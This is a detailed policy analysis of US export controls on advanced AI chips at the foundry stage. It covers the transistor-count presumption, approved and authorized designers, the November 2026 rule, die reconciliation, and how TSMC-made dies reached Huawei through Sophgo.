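| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Not stated |
| 2029 onward | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The limit for packages without HBM probably rises because ordinary processors gain transistors with each new node, and few of them use HBM. The gap in 2028 looks like an oversight. BIS may have meant the 35 billion limit to last until the next one begins, but a cautious foundry would apply the 30 billion limit until BIS clarifies the text.

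BIS also controls HBM shipped on its own. Paragraph 3A090.c covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of package or stack. An HBM3 stack has a bandwidth of about 819 gigabytes a second and an area of roughly 121 mm², which gives nearly 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Once the memory is in a package whose main function is processing, paragraph .c no longer applies and the processor determines the classification.

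### Counting transistors

The simplest way to estimate the transistor count is to multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. By common industry estimates, that density is about 29 million for TSMC's 16 nm process, 91 million for 7 nm and 138 million for 5 nm. A 400 mm² die would count as having about 12 billion transistors at 16 nm, 36 billion at 7 nm and 55 billion at 5 nm.

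This method usually overestimates the transistor count, because no real chip packs transistors at the maximum density everywhere. A result below the limit is therefore safe to rely on. If the result is slightly above the limit, the foundry may use standard design-checking software to count the transistors in the layout file. Counting them is much easier than working out what the chip does, but it still requires analysing the customer's file. A contract that forbids analysis could therefore block the count when the estimate is inconclusive.

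### False alarms

The process node alone is weak evidence of whether a chip is for AI. Foundries have used 16 nm and 14 nm processes for about ten years, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (2026) notes that phones, televisions and cars contain chips made with them. Most of these chips should have too few transistors to fall under control. Even the largest die a lithography machine can print, about 858 mm², would hold only some 25 billion transistors at 16 nm. Apple says its A17 Pro phone processor, made at 3 nm, has 19 billion.

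Since November 2026, however, designers from China and certain other countries can no longer use a chip's transistor count to show that it falls outside the controls. Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that TSMC had paused several shipments for Chinese and other designers while it checked them for compliance. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) adds that TSMC has not confirmed the pause, and that Tom's Hardware did not say how many shipments were held or for how long. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will stop some orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, which leaves Chinese designers mostly with 28 nm and 40 nm processes.

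The presumption can be far from the truth. A foundry would now have to presume that the Journey 5, a 16 nm driver-assistance chip from the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, is a controlled accelerator. Horizon rates the chip at 128 trillion operations a second, which at 8 bits gives a TPP of 1,024, so it would be outside 3A090 even if Horizon sold it for data centres.

The wording of the rule may cause further false alarms. One paragraph of the February 2025 text applies the presumption to chips *below* the transistor limits, while BIS's January explanation applies it to chips *exceeding* them. Only the January version fits the rest of the rule.

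### Missed chips

A low transistor count is good evidence that a chip is not a leading accelerator, but it doesn't prove that the chip falls outside 3A090. BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a product below the limits is an advanced AI chip. Meta's MTIA 200 may be an exception. It uses ordinary memory instead of HBM, and Meta reports 2.35 billion logic gates and 256 megabytes of shared memory on the die. At four transistors per gate and six per bit of memory, that comes to roughly 22 billion transistors, below the 30 billion limit, although the sum leaves out some circuits. Under the rough method, which uses die area, the estimate would be 58 billion and the foundry would stop the chip. A foundry that counted the transistors in the layout file instead might clear a design that belongs under 3A090.a.

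The more serious misses involve dies that someone later combines in one package. AMD's MI250X accelerator has 58 billion transistors on two identical dies, which puts each die just under the limit at about 29 billion. Each die alone has a TPP of 3,064 and would fall under paragraph .b, while the complete package has a TPP of 6,128 and falls under .a. AMD has no need to hide this, and BIS accepts its datasheets. But a foundry that made such a die for an unknown customer and never saw the package could misjudge the product even if it counted the transistors correctly.

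This is why BIS set its limits for the finished package and accepts the count only from companies that do the packaging or that it has vetted. The safeguard depends on the dies going to the packaging company the customer named. Dies that TSMC made for another customer ended up in Huawei's accelerators.

A false alarm is also easier to correct than a miss. A licence or a credible datasheet can release a car chip after some weeks, but a government can hardly recall accelerators that are already running in a foreign data centre. This is a reason to set a low transistor limit, and lowering it from 50 billion to 30 billion probably caught more accelerators than phone chips. It is a weaker reason to presume that every 16 nm chip from certain countries is an accelerator, since a single die at that node can't reach 30 billion transistors. Chinese designers who can no longer have ordinary chips made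 at TSMC can also turn to SMIC, which makes 14 nm chips in China, and BIS would then learn less about what they are making.

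## What a foundry must check about its customer

Whether a foundry needs a licence to ship a chip now depends largely on who designed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled data-centre chip. It introduced this presumption in January 2025, although some press reports in November 2026 described it as new. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), took effect on 19 November 2026. It makes the presumption harder to rebut for designers from certain countries and requires a licence for more of the chips that remain controlled.

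### The decisions in order

The foundry makes these decisions whenever it hands over a chip, because the rules cover transfers within a country as well as exports. For example, they cover a shipment of wafers from a TSMC fab to another company's packaging plant in Taiwan.

1. Does the chip contain logic made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors? If not, the presumption doesn't apply, though the ordinary performance tests still do.
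2. Who designed the chip, where is that company located, and where does its ultimate parent have its headquarters? National Law Review points out that the November rule treats location and parentage as separate grounds, so the foundry has to check both. It also has to check the Entity List.
3. Is the designer "approved" or "authorized"? If so, the foundry may use the designer's own performance figures to classify the chip.
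4. If the designer is neither, does it have its location or its ultimate parent in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil? If it does, the presumption stands. If it doesn't, a low transistor count can still rebut the presumption, provided that the right company vouches for the count.
5. If the chip is controlled under 3A090.a, in fact or by presumption, does this shipment need a licence? It always does when the designer is neither approved nor authorized. For other designers, the answer depends on the destination, the buyer and the use.

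Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national-security and missile-technology concerns for the United States. Vietnam is in D:1, for example, and Saudi Arabia is in D:4. China is in both, and also in the arms-embargo group D:5.

A foundry could previously clear a chip from a designer in any of these countries by counting transistors. The November rule closed that possibility in both its forms:

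| Evidence that rebuts the presumption | From January 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance figures from an approved designer | Accepted | Accepted |
| Performance figures from an authorized designer | Accepted, with vetting and reports | Accepted, with vetting and reports |
| The foundry's own transistor count, if it packages the chip outside Macau and D:5 | Accepted for any designer | Refused for designers in, or with an ultimate parent in, D:1, D:4, D:5 or the five named countries |
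| A transistor count from an approved packaging company | Accepted for any designer | Refused for the same designers |

The list of countries could grow, because the Secretary of Commerce can designate more destinations that need a licence for advanced chips. BIS describes the affected designers as those located in such destinations, so a new designation would probably stop that country's designers from relying on the transistor count too.

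### Approved designers

An approved designer is a company that BIS has vetted and put on a public list. The January 2025 list had 33 names. It included the main owners of custom accelerators (Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla), the design-services companies Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, and big chip sellers such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. It also included less obvious companies, such as Boeing and the payments firm Block. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it.

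A company that wants to join asks BIS for an advisory opinion and supplies details of its ownership and record-keeping. The End-User Review Committee, whose members come from several government agencies, then decides. It reviews the company's compliance history, its relationships with other firms, its ability to prevent diversion and the export controls of its home country. It also considers whether to inspect the company's premises. An approved company must report any material change promptly, and the committee can suspend or revoke its status.

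Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China, cannot join the list, even if their compliance record is perfect. BIS argued that they might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to a foundry in order to get restricted chips made.

A foundry can trust the datasheet of a designer on the list, but the designer's chips can still be controlled. If Nvidia's datasheet lists a GPU's TPP as 15,000, the foundry classifies the GPU as controlled and asks where it is going. If Qualcomm's datasheet shows that a phone processor is below the thresholds, the foundry can ship it as an ordinary chip.

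It can be unclear who counts as the designer of a custom accelerator. The January 2025 rule added five definitions to the regulations, including "front-end fabricator" and "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test", but did not define "designer". This makes no difference for a TPU that Google designs with Broadcom, because both companies are approved. But Broadcom's customers reportedly also include ByteDance, a Chinese company that could never be approved. If Broadcom counts as the designer of a ByteDance chip, the foundry may rely on Broadcom's figures. If ByteDance does, the foundry must presume that the chip is controlled, however small it is. A careful foundry would ask who drew up the architecture and apply the stricter interpretation.

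The designer's identity matters less when a chip actually exceeds the thresholds. BIS already requires a licence for advanced computing hardware "for an entity" that is based in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate owner is. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now reads those words to cover direct or indirect purchases by such a company. An order that Broadcom placed on ByteDance's behalf would therefore seem to need a licence.

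### Authorized designers and the December deadline

BIS created the authorized category so that companies it had not yet vetted could keep ordering chips. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls, such as Germany and Japan. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry the information the foundry has to report to BIS.

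At first, any company that met these conditions was authorized without applying. BIS planned that after 13 April 2026 a designer would also have to apply for approved status, and would be authorized for only 180 days while it waited. Less than a week before the deadline, BIS moved it to 31 December 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) explained that companies needed more time to apply and BIS needed more time to process the applications. BIS estimated that the extension would bring in 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers. These are rough paperwork estimates, but 20 additions would enlarge the original list by more than half.

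The November rule probably leaves the December date in place. BIS mentions no change to the date in its summary of the rule, and National Law Review's account of the foundry provisions describes authorized designers as a category that continues. The date also matters more under the November rule, because a designer that loses its authorized status now needs a licence for every controlled chip it orders.

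The two earlier notices differ on when the 180 days start. According to the January 2025 explanation, the period starts when the company submits its application. A designer that applied on 31 December 2026 would keep its status until 29 June 2027, but one that applied on 1 July 2026 would lose it by 28 December, before the new system began. The April 2026 notice says that applications must arrive by 31 December, "after which time" applicants may count as authorized for 180 days. That suggests a single period for everyone, starting at the deadline. It also suggests that a company founded in 2027 would be too late to apply for temporary status, whereas the 2025 text seems to let companies apply at any time.

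Until BIS settles these points, a foundry would be prudent to record the date of each customer's application and assume the earlier expiry date applies. A large accelerator takes several months to fabricate, so a designer could be authorized when production starts but lose that status before the wafers are ready to ship.

### When a transistor count is still enough

Outside the restricted countries, a designer that is neither approved nor authorized, such as a company in Chile or a German firm that missed the December deadline, can still have a simple chip made without a licence. But someone has to confirm that the finished package is below the transistor limit.

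The foundry can give this confirmation only for chips it packages itself. For other chips, an approved OSAT must give it. BIS reasoned that a foundry knows for certain what is in a package it has assembled, but has to take the customer's word for what another company will assemble.

The initial list of approved OSATs had 24 names, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE and Amkor. BIS compiled it by vetting packaging companies that already handled advanced logic chips. A designer that chooses an unlisted packaging company loses this option, even if its chip is tiny. The foundry must then presume that the chip is controlled, and since November it has needed a licence to ship such a chip.

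### Vetting forms and quarterly reports

The foundry must fill in a "know your customer" form for each authorized designer whose chips fall under 3A090.a. The questions cover whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it or any other party to the deal appears on the government's Consolidated Screening List, and whether the transaction has suspicious features, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a party that appears to be paying too much. Each question is worded so that "yes" is the worrying answer, and the foundry must investigate any unresolved "yes" as a red flag before it goes ahead.

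These questions would catch a careless front company but are less effective against a well-prepared one, which can rent an office, hire engineers and pay the market price. The foundry also has a commercial interest in accepting the answers, because the companies it is vetting are its customers.

Every three months the foundry sends BIS a report on its authorized designers. It contains the completed form, each designer's name, address and contact person, and a description of each type of 3A090.a chip, with the product name, the model number if the foundry knows it, and the quantity sold. The reporting periods end on the last day of January, April, July and October, and each report is due by the end of the following month. The first report covered the three months to 30 April 2025.

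These reports would be excellent evidence for counting custom accelerators because they link a quantity to a named design and a named customer. But they exclude approved designers, including Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Broadcom, which together account for most custom accelerators. BIS designed the reports to monitor newcomers rather than measure production. It has reserved the right to extend reporting to approved designers that raise security concerns, so it could obtain similar figures for those companies.

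### How the foundry rules came to change

The January 2025 rule depended on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS released in the same week. The presumption only classifies a chip as 3A090.a. The AI Diffusion Rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for that category, so the foundry needed a licence to ship a presumed 3A090.a chip anywhere.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The presumption remained in the regulations, but its consequences became doubtful. If TSMC made a chip for an unvetted designer and delivered it to a packaging company in Taiwan, the chip was still presumed to be controlled, but BIS had said it would not enforce the requirement for TSMC to seek a licence. Morrison Foerster describes wider uncertainty in this period about which parts of the rule still applied, since some had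 merely restated older guidance. BIS later clarified that certain controls from before 2025 remained in effect.

According to Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered*, BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that its licence requirement for advanced chips, which dates from November 2023, applies to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau wherever in the world they operate. A foundry therefore could not treat a Chinese company's office in Singapore as an ordinary Singaporean customer for a controlled chip. But the guidance was of little help when a company concealed its owners or when the foundry could not verify a chip's performance.

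Members of Congress also sent letters, Banks and Kim in June 2026 and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, in August. It is hard to say how much the letters contributed to the foundry provisions. When the rule appeared, Moolenaar praised it for closing loopholes in the export controls, but his statement did not mention foundries (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026).

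The rule may not have been BIS's initiative. In its announcement, the agency said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

Most of the rule concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also closed the gap that opened in May 2025. BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, and added a narrower worldwide requirement to section 744.23 of the regulations. The new requirement applies to 3A090.a chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorized. In the TSMC example, the company would now need a licence for its delivery within Taiwan and could no longer rely on a promise of non-enforcement.

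### Three customers

The examples below are invented, and each assumes that TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.

The first customer, an American cloud company on the approved list, orders a 3 nm accelerator with a TPP of 30,000. TSMC confirms that the order comes from the listed company and accepts its datasheet, according to which the chip falls well within 3A090.a. The worldwide licence requirement for unvetted designers doesn't apply. If TSMC packages the chips and sends them to a data centre in Texas, it needs no licence under the provisions described here.

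The American company might want the dies packaged in Malaysia, one of the five named countries. TSMC might not need a licence, because of the exclusion for recipients headquartered in the United States, but it would have to file a monthly report that lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. BIS warns that its filing instructions may change. A licence exception for chip manufacturing might also cover the shipment. BIS would receive a monthly count of these accelerators if they passed through Malaysia, but not if TSMC packaged them in Taiwan.

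The second customer is an Israeli start-up with a 5 nm inference chip that has a TPP of 6,000. Israel is not in group A:1 or A:5, so the start-up cannot be an authorized designer, as Holland & Knight stresses. Unless BIS has already approved the start-up, TSMC needs a licence for every delivery, even to a buyer in the United States. The manufacturing exception doesn't help, because for 3A090.a chips it also requires an approved or authorized designer. The start-up can apply for approval, but only designers from the qualifying countries get 180 days of temporary status while they wait.

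It is less clear whether the start-up would need a licence for a 7 nm camera chip with 8 billion transistors. Israel is in group D:4, and according to National Law Review, that is enough to prevent TSMC from relying on a transistor count. But BIS describes the affected designers as those in destinations that need a licence for advanced chips, and when it extended that requirement to the D:4 countries in 2023, it exempted several partners, including Israel. If the exemption also applies to the foundry provisions, TSMC can count the transistors and ship the chip without a licence. If it doesn't, the camera chip needs a licence, just as an accelerator would. TSMC would probably hold the order until it had an answer from BIS.

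The third customer is a company in Singapore with a Chinese parent. It orders a 7 nm video chip with 12 billion transistors and wants ASE to package it. Until 18 November 2026, ASE could confirm the transistor count and TSMC could ship the chip. The company now cannot be authorized or approved, both because it is in Singapore and because its parent is in China. The presumption therefore stands, and TSMC must get a licence for a chip that probably has nothing to do with AI.

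Hiding the parent would not help the Singapore company much, because its location alone prevents it from relying on a transistor count. It would have to seek approval, and the review committee would look into who owned it. The same owners would do better with a front company in Taiwan. If that company had no visible Chinese parent, it would appear to meet the conditions for an authorized designer, and until the December deadline only the foundry's own checks could stop it. After that it would have to apply to BIS, but it might still have 180 days of temporary status. Volume wafers take three to five months to make, so a front company with finished masks could receive a batch of chips before the government had decided on its application.

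### The first effects

Samsung and TSMC reportedly suspended some shipments within days of the rule. Both foundries had to recheck the location and ultimate parent company of every customer with an advanced chip in production, so a pause is understandable even if most of the affected orders turn out to be lawful.

BIS gave them little time for this. The November rule applied from the day it was published, whereas the January 2025 rule had given companies about two weeks to comply. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, but this exception does not appear to cover wafers still in the fab. A designer that ordered chips in September, when a transistor count was enough, could therefore need a licence for the finished chips in December.

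TSMC still generally offers affected Chinese designers its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, but reportedly without HBM or advanced packaging. Chips made on these processes fall outside the presumption, so TSMC doesn't have to prove anything about the designer. TSMC has a reason to go beyond the presumption and restrict memory and packaging, because someone could in principle join many old dies into a controlled accelerator, and this would be far less practical without them.

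South Korean companies are worried about losing business. The newspaper Electronic Times (2026) reported that the US government had sharply cut back the "fast track" that let foundries use approved OSATs to clear orders from designers in third countries, and that this could hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms. Six of the 24 companies on the initial OSAT list are Korean, including Samsung. Their approval is less useful now that their transistor counts no longer help designers in Southeast Asia or China. The article appeared on 17 November, before the rule took effect, so it is evidence of concern but not of lost orders.

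### Objections and BIS's answers

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the November rule. BIS has not yet had to answer their comments, so the only replies available to the main complaints are in the explanations it published with the rules.

Holland & Knight calls the November rule a significant new burden for companies throughout the chip supply chain, and the foundries have to do much of the checking. BIS addressed a similar concern in January 2025, arguing that putting the reporting duty on foundries keeps the total burden low, because very few can make these chips, and that foundries are best placed to know about their customers. It also expected most business to continue without a licence, because designers in Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries provide the vast majority of the foundries' revenue. These arguments are reasonable, but the last one does not help designers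 outside those places, such as those in Israel or Singapore.

A harder objection concerns harmless chips. In 2025 BIS called a foundry's count of the transistors in a package it had assembled "credible" and "reliable". The count is just as reliable when the designer is Malaysian, but BIS no longer accepts it in that case. BIS says the change provides oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip production elsewhere. This purpose is broader than finding disguised accelerators, which means the government wants to see, and be able to refuse, advanced chips of every kind for these designers. A foundry may be right that a television chip is not an accelerator, but that does not answer BIS's argument.

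BIS could better justify requiring approval by pointing to front companies. A transistor count describes only one package, and a designer that wanted to cheat could order a harmless chip first and use the relationship to order others later. Approval requires the government to look at the company itself. Whether this is worth the burden depends on how quickly BIS handles applications and licences. BIS explained the April extension by saying it needed more time to process applications from designers, and it has since created more reasons to apply.

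In January 2025 BIS also tried to reassure companies that were afraid to apply for approval by explaining that a refusal would not trigger any new licence requirement or prevent them from getting licences. That is still narrowly true, but since November a company that is neither approved nor authorized needs a licence for every 3A090.a chip anyway. For an Israeli accelerator start-up, approval used to be a convenience and is now nearly a condition of doing business with a foundry.

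Lawyers have objected most strongly to the way BIS explains its older rules. BIS maintains that "for an entity" has always had the broad meaning it now gives the phrase, which also covers some computing services, and that companies that broke the rule under this reading should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data-centre deployments contestable. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that a prohibition existed for three years without companies noticing it. The dispute is mainly about rented computing power, which BIS had previously advised was outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale. A foundry has weaker grounds to object over physical chips, because the October 2023 rule already covered shipments to third countries for Chinese-owned companies. A foundry that sold controlled chips to an intermediary, knowing that a Chinese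 company was the real buyer, would now have to consider whether to disclose those sales.

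## Keeping track of dies after they leave the fab

After a foundry has classified a chip and checked its customer, the dies still pass through several companies before a finished accelerator reaches its first owner. Company records are good evidence of where the dies went and how many there should be, but weaker evidence of who will use them. In the best-documented diversion of AI dies, TSMC apparently delivered what its customer had ordered, and the dies ended up in processors made by Huawei.

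### Who holds the dies

A foundry that also packages the chips, as TSMC does with CoWoS, can keep the dies on its own premises from the first wafer to the finished package. Otherwise, the foundry ships whole wafers to Intel or an OSAT, which holds the dies until the finished packages go to a contract manufacturer.

The company that holds the dies often doesn't own them. The customer, or a design-services company such as Broadcom, usually owns the wafers once it has paid for them, and the packaging company works on them to order. Customers also keep "die banks", stocks of finished wafers or loose dies waiting for packaging. These stocks can grow large when memory is scarce, but they take up very little room. In the earlier invented example, with two 800 mm² dies in each accelerator, one box of 25 wafers holds about 720 good dies, enough for 360 accelerators.

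American law continues to apply to the die through all these steps. According to National Law Review, a foreign-made chip that is covered by ECCN 3A090 and subject to the US regulations remains subject to them when built into a foreign-made board or server. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, cites reports that foundries such as TSMC stopped shipping orders to packaging plants in China, even when BIS had approved the packaging company.

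### Giving each die an identity

Every wafer carries an engraved number, but the dies on it look alike. The best time to number them is during wafer test, when a tester already touches each one. The tester can burn a number into tiny fuses on each die to record its production lot, wafer and position on the wafer. If the design has no such fuses, the only way to tell one good die from another after cutting is to keep them in order.

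The packaging company can engrave a code on the package and record which dies and memory stacks went into it. At final test, someone can also store a secret cryptographic key in the chip. A key is stronger evidence than an engraved code, which anyone can copy. A verifier sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with its key, and the verifier checks the signature against a register that the manufacturer keeps.

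Identifying a chip by its fuses or a key depends on the designer, who decides whether to include them and who can read them. Google could build strong identities into its TPUs because it controls the design. A designer that planned to hand its chips to someone else would have no reason to include an identity, although the foundry could still record each wafer and its map of good dies.

### A reconciliation with a gap

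To check that no dies have gone missing, a monitor compares the foundry's count of good dies with the packaging company's total of dies in packages, dies it damaged or rejected, and dies in storage. The two figures should match.

Suppose a foundry starts 1,000 wafers of the accelerator in the earlier example, scraps 20 during fabrication and ships 980. The records for the quarter are:

| Entry | Whose record | Dies |
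|---|---|---|
| Good dies on the 980 wafers | Foundry | 28,200 |
| Dies used in 12,400 packages | Packaging company | 24,800 |
| Dies damaged or rejected | Packaging company | 400 |
| Dies in storage | Packaging company | 1,800 |
| Dies missing from the packaging records | Difference | 1,200 |

The missing dies would be enough for 600 accelerators. Before suspecting theft, the monitor should look for ordinary causes, beginning with the dates. If one box of 25 wafers left the foundry on the last day of the quarter and arrived in the next, it would account for about 720 of the missing dies. The packaging company may also have stricter standards than the foundry, and might have set aside another 300 dies after its cameras found chipped edges, without recording them as rejects. The customer's engineers might have taken 80 more for reliability tests.

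Those explanations leave 100 dies unaccounted for, or 0.4% of the total. The monitor could then compare the records wafer by wafer to see whether the missing dies came from a few wafers or were spread over many. A scattered loss would suggest small counting errors, but if all 100 came from four wafers, someone should find out where those wafers went.

Scrap could hide more dies than a gap of this size. The 980 wafers also contain about 34,500 dies that failed the wafer test. If someone could salvage a tenth of these by switching off faulty circuits, they would have enough dies for more than 1,700 accelerators. The 20 wafers recorded as scrap might hold another 575 good dies if the foundry had kept the wafers intact. Proof that scrap was destroyed is therefore as important as the count of good dies.

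Memory deliveries provide a separate check. At eight stacks each, 12,400 packages need 99,200 stacks of HBM, so a delivery of 110,000 would leave 10,800 to be explained. This check is most valuable when the foundry does its own packaging, because the same company then records both how many dies are made and how many are packaged.

Reconciliation can expose theft, secret overproduction and careless bookkeeping, but not a customer that receives every die it paid for and passes them on.

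### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, when the United States tightened its controls on chips made for the company with American technology. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, was not on the Entity List at the time, so it could order chips from TSMC as long as they were below the performance thresholds.

The House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei in a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, to BIS. According to the letter, Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them. In October 2024, Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. There is strong evidence that Sophgo's design matches Huawei's die, but there is much less public evidence about who arranged the transfer and who at Sophgo knew of it.

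The main events were:

- **2023 and 2024:** TSMC makes the dies for Sophgo.
- **October 2024:** The research firm TechInsights finds a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. TSMC stops shipping to the customer and alerts the US government.
- **November 2024:** The US Commerce Department orders TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips made at 7 nm and below.
- **January 2025:** BIS adds Sophgo to the Entity List and issues its rule on foundry due diligence.
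- **April 2025:** Reuters reports that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.
- **August 2026:** Moolenaar's letter still describes the penalty as "potential".

TechInsights exposed the diversion by taking a finished product apart. In a teardown, engineers open the package, photograph the die and cut through it to measure its transistors and wiring under an electron microscope. Foundries build these structures in slightly different ways, even at nodes with the same name, so engineers can identify the manufacturer from the measurements. To identify the customer, someone has to compare the die with the foundry's own design files. The South China Morning Post, carrying the Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the Ascend 910B.

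The teardown was decisive but late, because TSMC had been making the dies since 2023. One sample also proves only that some dies were diverted, so estimates of the total rely on other evidence.

### How many dies and how much money

The published estimates range from about 2 million to 3 million dies:

- PhoneArena's *Huawei's chip workaround could cost Apple's chipmaker over $1 billion* repeats a figure of more than 2 million chips that Huawei obtained.
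- TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) relays an estimate of nearly 3 million chips matching the design.
- The House committee writes of "millions" of dies and values the wafers at roughly $500 million, citing SemiAnalysis.

These figures can be reconciled. By common estimates, a 7 nm wafer cost about $10,000 and the Ascend 910B's main die measures around 665 mm². At that price, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers, which would hold 4 million dies at the 80 per wafer given by the gross-die formula. A 50% yield would leave 2 million good dies, and a 75% yield would leave 3 million. The simple yield formula gives 51% at 0.1 defects per cm², but Huawei's design has spare processor cores, so the usable share was probably higher. The lower figure may also count only the dies known to have reached Huawei.

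The reported penalty only weakly confirms SemiAnalysis's $500 million estimate. The two figures are consistent, because BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the unauthorised transactions. But SemiAnalysis published its estimate about a week after Reuters reported the penalty, and an analyst could have reached a similar figure by halving the penalty.

Even the low estimate is large. The Ascend 910B performs roughly a third as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, so 2 to 3 million dies could provide about 650,000 to 970,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei had enough memory and packaging to use them all. Epoch AI attributes a combined total of about 560,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei and Cambricon for 2025, and some of those chips probably contain the diverted dies. The newer Ascend 910C uses two dies per package, so the same stock would make half as many 910Cs as 910Bs.

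### What TSMC could see

After the case became public, TSMC wrote in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products and how. It added that, despite its best efforts, it can't guarantee that regulators will never find it in breach of export law. Evertiq's *No foolproof method to keep AI chips away from China, TSMC warns* (2025) quotes the passage.

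Much of this is true, because many of TSMC's customers sell chips to other companies, which build them into products TSMC never sees. But TSMC was under investigation when it wrote this, and it does look further when it has a commercial reason, as when it checks on customers' data-centre construction.

The size of the order was also a clue. Millions of very large dies need millions of buyers or some very big data centres, and Sophgo had no publicly known business on that scale. A foundry can ask a little-known designer where 50,000 wafers' worth of processors will go without analysing a confidential layout. There is no public record of whether TSMC asked or what Sophgo answered.

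These details could affect the penalty. Export rules aimed at Huawei depend partly on what the supplier knew, and US regulations define "knowledge" to include being aware that something is highly probable. But BIS might not need to prove that TSMC knew Huawei was involved, because if the dies exceeded the limits for advanced chips, TSMC would have needed a licence to send them to any Chinese company.

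### The penalty case

Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, noted that it was unclear how and when the investigation would be resolved, and it is still unclear. The House committee's August 2026 letter mentions only a potential $1 billion penalty, and neither BIS nor TSMC appears to have announced a settlement since.

In a comparable case, the American equipment maker Applied Materials shipped about $126 million of chipmaking tools through its Korean subsidiary without the required licences, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026). The shipments ended in July 2022, and the company settled in February 2026, three years and seven months later. The same interval after TSMC's last shipments to Sophgo would end in May 2028. Applied Materials paid twice the transaction value, the legal maximum, which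 shows that BIS is willing to demand the full amount.

A $1 billion fine would equal a little over two days of TSMC's revenue at its mid-2026 rate. The investigation may already have had more effect than the fine would, since the committee says TSMC has cut ties with other companies over similar concerns.

### Which present rules would have raised an alarm

If Sophgo placed the same order today, TSMC would have to stop at the first delivery, because it must presume that a 7 nm chip from a Chinese designer is a controlled accelerator. The January 2025 rule still allowed a transistor count to rebut that presumption, but a count would have helped little. By the rough method, a 665 mm² die at 7 nm has up to about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit.

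| Rule | Effect on an order like Sophgo's | When |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption for chips at 16/14 nm and below (2025, stricter since November 2026) | TSMC must treat the chip as controlled | Before the first delivery |
| Worldwide licence for chips from unvetted designers (November 2026) | TSMC needs a licence wherever it sends the dies | Before the first delivery |
| Entity List | Stops Sophgo now, but BIS listed it only after the diversion | January 2025 |
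| Customer forms and quarterly reports | None, because they cover authorized designers | Never |
| Monthly reports on five countries | None, unless the dies went to a US-headquartered recipient there | Probably never |
| Data-centre control | None at the foundry, because Sophgo was buying dies and not computing power | Probably never |

If the current rules had applied in 2023, the warning would have come at least nine months before the teardown. The rules would not have revealed Huawei's involvement, but TSMC would have needed the US government's permission before delivering anything. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS presumes it will refuse most applications involving China, but reviews those for certain less powerful products case by case.

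This is an easy test because Sophgo is openly Chinese. Moolenaar was more worried about designers outside China. He warned in his letter that foundries might use the gap left by BIS's May 2025 announcement to ship unpackaged dies to unvetted companies in other countries. He suggested either clearer guidance or the separate worldwide licence requirement that BIS adopted in November. According to Electronic Times, the accompanying transistor-count limits for packaging companies are a way to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

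The rules are still weaker against a company that qualifies as an authorized designer but conceals its owner. Moolenaar also asked BIS whether it had found any diversion that happened because foundries didn't follow the 2025 rule. A public answer would be better evidence of how well the rule works than the absence of another known case like Sophgo.

### Reports on finished chips

BIS learns more about packaged chips if they go to US-headquartered recipients in Malaysia or one of the other four countries named in the November rule. The exporter's monthly report must give the final destination, any additional end users and the transaction date, as well as the parties, product and quantity, according to National Law Review. The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so BIS should know about a shipment within about five weeks.

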